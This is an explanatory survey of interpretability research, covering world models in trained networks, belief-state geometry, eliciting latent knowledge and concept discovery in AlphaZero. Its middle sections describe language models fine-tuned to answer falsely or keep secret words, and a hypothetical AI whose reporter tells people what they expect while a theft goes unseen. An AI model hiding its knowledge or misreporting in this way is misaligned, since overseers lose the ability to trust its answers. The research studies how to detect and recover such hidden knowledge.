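Networks of the same kind, trained on the same kind of orbits, learned something like Newton's description when they could use only a little of the past and something like Kepler's when they could use more. The Keplerian networks also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

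This is a plausible explanation of the earlier failure, but the new task was easier. Each system had one planet, and the strength of the sun's gravity was always the same, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass. The tests also differed. A probe shows that force can be read from the activations, whereas Vafa's group tested whether force guides generalisation, and a network could pass the first test but fail the second.

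A good fit can mislead someone trying to identify a network's ontology. A researcher who looked only for force in the long-history network would have found it with an R² of 0.9, and might have concluded that the network had learned Newton's law. They would have noticed the mistake only if they had also thought to look for ellipses. Physicists already knew both descriptions, and Liu and colleagues note that their probes require researchers to know in advance what to look for.

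### Calculating the shape of a network's beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated what an ideal predictor of a known world would have to keep track of, then looked for it in the activations of a network trained on data from that world.

One data source, called Mess3, has three hidden states. At each step, it has a 90 percent chance of staying in its current state and a 5 percent chance of moving to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which is usually A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. The usual letter has a probability of 85 percent, and the other two have 7.5 percent each. The network is given only the letters.

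An ideal observer who knows these rules can't see the state, but can keep a probability for each one. The list of probabilities is called a belief state. Before any letters arrive, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after a first letter A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the observer updates the belief in three steps:

1. Allow for a possible move. State 1 now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725. States 2 and 3 each have 0.9 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.925 = 0.1138.
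2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the state prints B. This gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085.
3. Divide by the total, 0.1632, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The new belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

State 2 is now the most likely, but state 1 is still quite likely because the earlier A counts for something. If the letters had come in the opposite order, those two probabilities would be reversed. In general, an observer with belief η who sees the letter x updates to

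η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the entries.

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. The next letter does the same to that copy, and over many letters the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. This gave the researchers a specific shape to look for.

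They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, then used linear regression to map the 64 activations in its last layer to the three probabilities. The fractal appeared clearly. The average squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

A regression with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce a desired shape by accident, so the researchers ran controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the letter sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20 percent of the sequences, it worked about as well on the other 80 percent. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

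The Mess3 result could simply reflect how well the network predicts the next letter. The probabilities of the next letter determine the belief, so a network that predicts the next letter well already has most of this information in its output. A better test needs different beliefs that give the same next-letter prediction.

A source that repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit is a simple example. Someone who has just started watching and sees 01 knows that the next digit is the random one, while someone who sees 10 can't tell whether it is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both should give 0 and 1 equal odds for the next digit, but their beliefs about later digits differ.

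The researchers tested a more complicated source of this type, which prints two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This source produces 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-digit predictions. So the network preserved distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction but could affect later ones.

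No single layer represented this geometry well. The researchers found it only when they combined the activations from all the layers, so searching one layer at a time would have missed it.

### Whether networks use these beliefs

Shai and colleagues showed that belief states can be read from the activations, but they didn't test whether the network uses them. Later work has begun to test this. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers replaced a transformer's representation of a belief with one from a different sequence, then compared the transformer's new predictions with those Bayesian reasoning gives for the substituted belief. They also inserted mixtures of the old and new beliefs. They concluded that the transformer had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and hadn't just memorised cases.

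The next-letter problem affects these interventions too. According to *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), changing a belief usually also changes the network's representation of the next token, and that second change alone could explain the effect. The researchers therefore changed beliefs only in directions that leave the next prediction the same. They report that these changes had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

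*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Researchers who claim that a network has a particular set of states should show that those states follow the expected transitions on new data, and that changing a state has the specific effect they predicted. A good fit to a predicted shape doesn't establish either.

### Data whose most compact model is quantum

Mess3 has a simple explanation in terms of hidden states, and most people would look for one. A gambler who sees too many sixes, for example, might suspect that the casino sometimes swaps in a loaded die. Some sequences have no exact explanation of this kind without infinitely many hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on such sequences in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*.

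One of their sources, the Bloch Walk, prints the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. A device with a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, could generate it. The printed symbols are ordinary data, and an observer can predict them with two ordinary numbers, x and z, that describe the qubit. With the settings used in the experiments, the probabilities of the next symbol are approximately:

- P(0) = 0.25 + 0.069z and P(1) = 0.25 − 0.069z
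- P(2) = 0.25 + 0.069x and P(3) = 0.25 − 0.069x

At first, x and z are both zero, and the four symbols are equally likely. If the first symbol is 0, z becomes 0.27, and the chance of another 0 rises to 26.9 percent. If a 2 comes next, x becomes 0.27 and z becomes −0.26. The chance of a 0 then falls to 23.2 percent, so the 2 has reversed the effect of the first symbol.

Unlike the numbers in a Mess3 belief, x and z can be negative and aren't probabilities of particular hidden states. The geometry helps explain why a finite list of states isn't enough. With three hidden states, beliefs lie in a triangle with one corner for each state, and more states add more corners. The qubit's possible values of x and z form a disc, which has no corners.

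The networks ran on ordinary computers, which is why the researchers call the representations "nominally" quantum. Activations are continuous numbers, so a network can store x and z as easily as anything else. But it isn't a substitute for a large quantum computer, because tracking n qubits can require up to 4ⁿ numbers.

The researchers also used the Moon process, which no finite classical or quantum model can generate exactly. They call it post-quantum because it can be generated by a three-dimensional model from a broader family of mathematical theories that relax some of the rules of quantum mechanics.

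They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network (which read one symbol at a time) on eight-symbol sequences. They mapped the activations to the beliefs in each source's most compact model. For the transformers and one of the recurrent designs, they also compared the angles between pairs of mapped beliefs with the angles that theory predicts. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00. For a classical approximation based on the last three symbols, it was 0.42 to 0.56 on the Bloch Walk and 0.36 on the Moon process. Untrained networks didn't show the predicted shapes.

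Riechers and colleagues conclude that networks discover the most compact model of their data, whether it is classical, quantum or post-quantum. However, the classical approximation is only one of many possible rivals to the quantum description, and it is a poor match for a continuous disc. With sequences of only eight symbols, a finite classical model could reproduce the data exactly with a separate state for every possible history, although it would need more than 20,000 states for the Bloch Walk. The evidence therefore favours the quantum description because it is compact and fits well, but doesn't rule out a classical one.

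The Bloch Walk has the same problem as Mess3. The difference between P(0) and P(1) gives z, and the difference between P(2) and P(3) gives x, so accurate predictions already determine the point on the disc. Another quantum source in the study, FRDN, avoids this problem because it prints only two symbols, and their probabilities aren't enough to determine the belief. The transformer's activations fitted the compact model well there too, which makes FRDN better evidence than the Bloch Walk.

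The argument that the networks *use* these representations rests on how well they fit, and on the fit improving as prediction improved. Interventions like those in *Beliefs in feedback* would be stronger evidence. The researchers also recalculated the map from activations to beliefs at each stage of training, so their results don't show whether an interpretation made early in training would still have worked later, as it would need to in order to survive a shift.

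### An ontology few people would choose

Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to finding an ontology that an everyday observer wouldn't choose. Most people who saw four symbols in a nearly random order would look for a short list of conditions that the source switches between, but the networks' activations fit a description with no such list. Nobody gave the networks this description or labelled any data with it, and unlike the imagined agent that can think only in classical atoms, they weren't restricted to one vocabulary.

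The researchers already knew the concept, though. They chose the quantum source, calculated its geometry and then looked for that geometry in the network. Quantum mechanics is about a century old, and earlier mathematical work had described the Moon process. An interpreter who had never heard of a qubit might have seen a disc in the activations without knowing what it represented.

Still, the theory derives the compact model from the statistics of the data, rather than starting with human categories as some earlier studies did. The model is unique up to a linear change of coordinates, and in principle researchers could calculate it for a process that nobody has named. This suggests another blind experiment, in which interpreters would receive only the sequences and the activations. They would have to report how many numbers the network tracks and how each symbol changes them, then use those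 rules to predict new sequences.

They could succeed at this without knowing that physicists call the object a qubit. Success would not show that they understood it by Benson-Tilsen's standard, that is, well enough to build another source of the same kind.

### The world's structure and the network's

Researchers know exactly what produced the data in a synthetic world, but they can't assume that the network has the same structure. The planets obeyed Newton's law in every simulation, and some of the networks represented ellipses better than forces. The Othello games used a 64-square board, and the networks partly merged boards that allowed the same moves. Scoring a network against the simulator alone would count both results as failures to learn the world and miss what the networks had learned.

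The theory of belief states comes closer to describing the network, because it describes what an ideal predictor has to distinguish, but it doesn't determine how a particular network makes those distinctions. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by choosing its weights by hand. It perfectly predicts the source whose third digit depends on the first two, but it doesn't represent belief states linearly. A linear probe would give misleading results on this network, even though the answer key for the world would be the same.

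A transformer can also arrive at the predicted beliefs by a different computation from the ideal observer's. An ideal observer updates one belief after each letter, while a transformer processes the earlier letters in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports two fractals in transformers trained on Mess3. The one in the final layer matched the predicted beliefs, but the one between attention and the MLP had a markedly different shape. The paper explains this second fractal as a sum of contributions from earlier letters, with more distant letters counting for less. Someone who knew only the ideal update rule wouldn't have expected it.

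Hand-built networks like Goldstein's would be good for testing interpretability methods, because someone already knows what every weight is for. However, they provide no evidence about what ordinary training produces. With networks trained on synthetic data, researchers know how the data was produced but still have to discover what is inside the network.

These answer keys are also hard to extend to realistic data. The sources in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues say that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has. They also say that calculating the ideal beliefs becomes intractable as the hidden structure and the context grow. A language model would therefore have to store a compressed version, and researchers would need to find out which distinctions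 it keeps and which it discards without a complete list to start from.

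## Language models trained to know more than their answers say

Nobody can list everything a language model has learned from its training text, but researchers can teach a model particular facts, train it to hide them or answer wrongly, and then test whether anyone can recover them from its activations. These experiments are attempts at eliciting latent knowledge, a problem from alignment research.

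### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor is a network that takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them.

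Some plans produce footage that looks good even though the outcome is bad. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that footage reliably, the predictor has to represent the screen somewhere in its activations. To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly when they can't.

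Suppose the predictor has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point. People have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator works out the values of people's variables from the predictor's. It finds the point where the predictor represents a diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
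- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Footage shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | Yes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft | No | Empty stand | No | No |
| Later: theft behind a screen | No | Diamond | No | Yes |

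People can label only the first two cases reliably. The reporters agree on both, so they have the same training loss, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't separate them. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the human simulator, because it copies their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for solutions, and one proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. In the proposal's example, two worlds have identical footage but the diamond is safe in only one, and the human simulator gives the same answers in both.

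### Why ontology mismatch is the hard case

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. The builder might propose having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then make mistakes in training. But a reporter could avoid these mistakes by simulating a better observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would still miss a trick based on something people don't understand, such as an obscure fact about transistors.

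The builder next proposes using AI assistants to improve people's understanding. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way.

Finally, the builder proposes that people adopt the best predictive model that training can find and use it to label the difficult cases. This works if the new model keeps the variables for "diamond" and "robber" and adds others. In the worst case, called an ontology mismatch, the new model has no such variables. People who adopted it could predict the footage but couldn't say whether the diamond was there. There may still be a correct translation, but people can no longer produce the labels that would identify it.

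Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. This could favour the direct translator when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, because the direct translator then only has to look up a few facts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. That model has a fixed size, but the translation can get longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, for example, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to work through atoms, molecules and solid objects first. When the mismatch is that large, the penalty could favour the human simulator instead.

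Christiano and colleagues are most worried about messy mismatches, in which a system's thinking doesn't consist of anything people would recognise as abstractions. They don't expect the mismatch to be mainly about physics. They suggest that ontology identification might be 50 percent of the remaining difficulty or only 5 percent.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

The main experimental stand-in is from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition questions, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For example, Alice accepts 23 + 45 = 68, while Bob accepts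 23 + 45 = 78.

The researchers trained linear probes on activations from Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. The test imitates the vault, where people can check only easy cases and the system may answer falsely on the rest.

A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to detect either whether a statement is true or what the model is about to answer. These match when Alice answers, just as the two reporters agree on the training cases, but differ when Bob answers. In the middle layers, probes usually still tracked the truth when Bob answered, but in later layers they sometimes tracked his answers instead. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. They could choose this layer using only Alice's easy questions.

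They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best of the seven methods scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76, or 75 percent with the unrounded scores.

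It recovered 89 percent of the gap when the researchers didn't limit training to easy questions and testing to hard ones. Its success also depended on the subject. On hard questions, it recovered 92 percent for the sentiment of product reviews but only 40 percent for science questions.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that flags unusual patterns in the probes' outputs across all layers. Trained on Alice's easy questions as examples of normal patterns, it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. It did worst on subjects where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it was detecting the change in behaviour and not just Bob's name. A detector like this could warn people not to trust an answer, even if nobody could translate what the model knew.

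This is good evidence that a model can represent the truth in a readable form while giving a different answer. But the researchers trained the probes on a truthful mode that the models already had. They acknowledge that a model might instead always use a single mechanism that is wrong only on questions people can't check. Predicting human judgements would be one such mechanism. On the easy questions, a probe could not distinguish it from knowledge of the truth.

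### Looking for truth without labels

One way to avoid depending on human labels is to look for a feature that behaves as knowledge should. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which records a model's activations for a question followed by "yes" and for the same question followed by "no". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to 1, and to be confident about one of them. For each question, the probe minimises

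[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can meet these demands without tracking knowledge. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana". Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Both terms are then zero, so a probe for "banana" scores as well as a perfect probe for truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

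In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They then trained CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on the activations these prompts produced in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. All three methods fell to chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two simpler methods and many of the CCS probes became good at telling which word had been added.

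The researchers then replaced the random words with a sentence giving the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. In a subtler test, the prompt gave examples of Alice's answers without stating her opinion of the text in question. Her answers were correct except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while still doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers.

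Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not track Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, for example, a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. Even so, they expect better methods to have a similar problem. A capable model benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. A search for consistency could therefore find a human simulator.

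The quirky models partly support this criticism. CCS probes recovered 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions. CCS's main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from questions nobody can label. However, Mallen and colleagues found that CCS probes rarely switched to following Bob's answers in later layers, whereas supervised probes sometimes did. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping and normalising the activations. That might deal with "Banana", but it is harder to see how it would separate a model's knowledge from a character's beliefs.

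### Asking a model about activations

A probe answers one fixed question, but researchers can also train a language model to answer any question about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, call such a model an Activation Oracle. It starts as a copy of the model that the researchers want to study. They give it a written question with placeholder words, and add the recorded activations at those positions after an early layer:

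h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the placeholder's own activation vector and v is the recorded one. The formula scales v to the length of h, so a large activation doesn't outweigh the rest of the question.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words that came before or after the recorded activations. They then used the oracles on fine-tuned copies of the original model, although the training data had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

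One test used a game from *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), in which a model was trained to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its prompts nor its training data. Karvonen and colleagues tested 20 such models, each with its own word. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On another test, in which models secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent against 52. On two of three secret-keeping tests, it matched or beat the best methods that used only prompts. The best of those methods made the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

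Another test taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. The oracle received activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for the three open models, compared with 5 percent for a model without the training, and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly, so the oracle missed most of the facts they could state. The models may be part of the problem, because they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

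These results are some evidence about whether an interpretation survives a change in the model, since the oracle worked on copies that had learned new facts and habits. But this fine-tuning is narrow and probably leaves most of a model's concepts in place, so it is a mild ontological shift. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guessed wrongly and would answer even when they had little information.

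An oracle can also learn a shortcut that resembles the human simulator. It can use the activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because the shortcut can produce the same answers as a perfect oracle. The tests with secret words and invented people avoid this problem because the answers aren't in the text. The paper also identifies flaws in the standard training data, and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers at once.

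Other recent work changes what the reader produces. *PRISM* (2026) describes a model that lists the instructions another model is following. The first model receives activations from the reply but not from the prompt, and researchers can score its list against the real instructions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method doesn't require written questions, so it could in principle bring up a concept that nobody had asked about. However, the descriptions make false claims about the text that produced the activation, and these don't become less frequent with training. This may be because the training rewards descriptions that help the second model, whether or not they are true.

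*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) uses questions about the model's own workings. Some models send each word to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The text doesn't contain the answer, but the researchers can look it up exactly. A model could still do fairly well by learning which expert usually handles "cat".

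Some researchers think models are especially good at reading their own activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model instead of a separate reader, and cites findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that this follows from how the models are built, since a model already works with its own activations and another model has to learn to read them. For ontology identification, this means that using a copy of the model as the reader avoids only half of the translation, because the copy may share all the original's concepts and still have no human words for some of them.

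### The missing mismatch

The main objection to these experiments is that everything the models hide is already a human concept, such as the word "moon", a favourite food or a correct sum. The researchers chose facts they could state in a sentence. This gives them known answers to check against, but it leaves out ontology mismatch, the case that Christiano and colleagues consider hardest.

The usual reply is that a method that fails here would also fail in the harder case. This seems right as long as the model has the information. For the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues checked this by training a probe with correct labels directly on Bob's contexts. That probe recovered 98 percent of the gap, so the information was there even when another probe fell short. The low scores on the invented people are harder to interpret, because the models may not have stored those facts robustly. A success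 shows much less than a failure, since a reader that can name a secret word may only have learned to match activations to words already in its vocabulary.

Researchers could build a mismatch into such an experiment, possibly starting with the orbit networks that Liu and colleagues trained. Networks that could use 100 past positions represented the shape of a planet's ellipse more precisely than the force on the planet, so a reporter that answers questions about force would have to translate from shape to force. To create a human simulator, the researchers could use labels from people who assume that a planet's distance from the sun is always halfway between its minimum and maximum. These people are always right about circular orbits, so training on circular orbits couldn't separate the translator from the human simulator.

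The test would use elongated orbits. If a planet's distance varies from 0.5 to 1.5, the force at its nearest point is four times the force at a distance of 1, because force is proportional to 1/r². The direct translator would give 4 and the human simulator would give 1, and both could be checked against the simulation. This mismatch is mild, because physicists know how to convert between the two descriptions.

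A harder version of the test would ask about distinctions the network doesn't make. Vafa's group found that networks trained on Othello partly merged boards with the same legal moves. If researchers could train a network that merged them completely, a good reporter would answer that the network doesn't represent the colour of a particular tile, and a reporter that always guessed a colour would fail.

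### What a finite set of answers leaves open

Even a perfect reading of the network might not settle how a human concept applies in unfamiliar situations. Alignment researchers Alex Flint and Robert Miles argue this by supposing that someone has solved the problem with an automatic method. The method takes a predictor and human answers to a limited set of easy cases, and produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

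If the reporter is never wrong about a "yes", people can add its new answers to the easy set and run the method again, extending the set a little each round. If researchers can always find a predictor whose computations are useful for the next step, the process can stop only when it has covered every case. A small set of answers to factual questions would then determine how the concept applies everywhere, including in situations nobody had imagined.

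Flint and Miles find this hard to believe, because people extend their concepts according to what they care about. In their example, the organisers of a paragliding event separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot then arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have put this pilot in either group, depending on why they wanted the distinction.

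In another example, a machine turns an object into its mirror image, atom by atom. The owner of a diamond probably wouldn't mind. A mirrored dog would look healthy, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A system that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to treat rotating a dog as harmless and reflecting it as harmful. Flint and Miles ask where the system could get that distinction if it wasn't in the human answers.

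Flint and Miles don't claim to have proved that the method is impossible, and critics have found several weak points in their argument. The guarantee of never being wrong is very strong. If each round had an independent 1 percent chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of adding none in 100 rounds would be only 37 percent. Some critics also point out that repeating the process can't create information that wasn't in the original answers. Flint and Miles agree, and see this as a reason to doubt that any method could meet both guarantees.

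A more practical objection is that a reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous" about the mirrored dog, and a planner could choose only plans with a clear "yes". Flint and Miles reply that the reporter would still need to know which changes make a case ambiguous, and that this also depends on people's values. The objection is partly convincing for the diamond in the vault, because a theft hidden by a screen is a clear case that people would understand if they could see it. A reporter that handled such cases and declined the rest could be very useful. But researchers would need to test whether it declined the right ones, and current experiments can't test this because every question in them has a definite answer that they already know.

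## Teaching people concepts taken from a model

Researchers could already state every fact that they hid in those language models. A program that plays chess better than any person may rely on ideas that nobody has stated. Chess also lets researchers check whether people have learned such an idea, because those who have should find better moves. Researchers first searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, for concepts that players already have. They later searched it for concepts that players lack, and tried to teach these to four grandmasters. The second study is the most direct response yet to the criticism that interpretability finds only familiar ideas.

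### Familiar concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore sequences of moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) studies the network without the search. Image and language networks may share our concepts because people made their training data, but that explanation doesn't work for AlphaZero.

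The researchers defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops, and 0 otherwise. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety, and the researchers wrote 116 more. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from AlphaZero's activations at every layer and at many points during training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also trained probes on the raw positions and on a network with random weights, to distinguish what AlphaZero had learned from what a probe could predict from the board alone.

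The probes predicted many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of a million, then rose quickly. The team also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two sides in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 steps, the resulting piece weights were close to the values players normally use. Material began to matter at about 2,000 steps, and king safety only after 8,000.

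Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they judged king safety. His reading of the games supports the order the probes suggested.

The probes left much of the network unexplained. Their accuracy typically stopped rising by about layer 10 of 20, and sometimes fell after that. Accuracy for Stockfish's measure of threats also fell late in training, as AlphaZero got stronger. McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts covered only the earlier layers. They also broke the activations into recurring patterns, using a method that needs no labels, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

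The researchers examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. The probe overrated White in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero's network anticipates the capture, whereas Stockfish leaves it to a separate search. If so, the errors revealed something that the network represents and the human formula omits. But people could recognise it only because capturing a queen is a familiar idea.

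In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. They may be right, but the network might also have discarded the human concepts after using them, or stored them in a form that was harder to detect.

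### Finding a concept in a choice between plans

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that machines have and people don't, without using a list of known concepts. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised him and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

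The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps whoever learns it to solve a task. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations. Their method starts from the search, in which AlphaZero settles on one line of play and rejects others. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They therefore look for a vector v that solves this problem:

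minimise Σ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, respectively. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights favours vectors that use only a few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the search also needs some minimum gap between the two lines.

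Suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move, their activations are (2, 1, 0) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one. After two moves, they are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) works because the first neuron is higher on the chosen line both times. Neither the second nor the third neuron works alone. Many other vectors also fit these two comparisons, so the researchers add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. For plans meant to prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

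They also chose positions that were more likely to involve an unfamiliar idea. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger version should score about 61 percent against the weaker one. They then kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves. These disagreements probably come from something AlphaZero learned late in training.

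Chess players can't learn much from a vector, so the researchers searched for other positions to use as examples, where the same vector favoured AlphaZero's chosen line at every step. They called these positions the concept's prototypes. Each prototype is a chess puzzle with AlphaZero's move as its solution.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Some of the many vectors the method produced represented known ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the vectors they could teach to another network. This student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. They used the latest version that chose the same move as the finished one on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others.

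Students learned these positions much faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. They must therefore have learned something generally useful from the prototypes, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from one specific concept. A student that shares AlphaZero's design and early training is also much easier to teach than a person.

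The second filter was for novelty. As a preliminary check, the researchers counted how many independent directions they needed to describe the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games. The counts were 8,269 and 7,857 in layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 in the layer that chooses moves. For the raw positions, the counts were almost equal, at 728 and 730. This suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, so the researchers concentrated their search on these two layers.

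For each concept vector, they then measured how well the most important directions from each set of games could reconstruct it:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

Suppose a concept is the vector (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). The human direction reproduces only the 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction reproduces only the 0.8, which leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. The researchers repeated the calculation with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error every time. This removed another 27.1 percent, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

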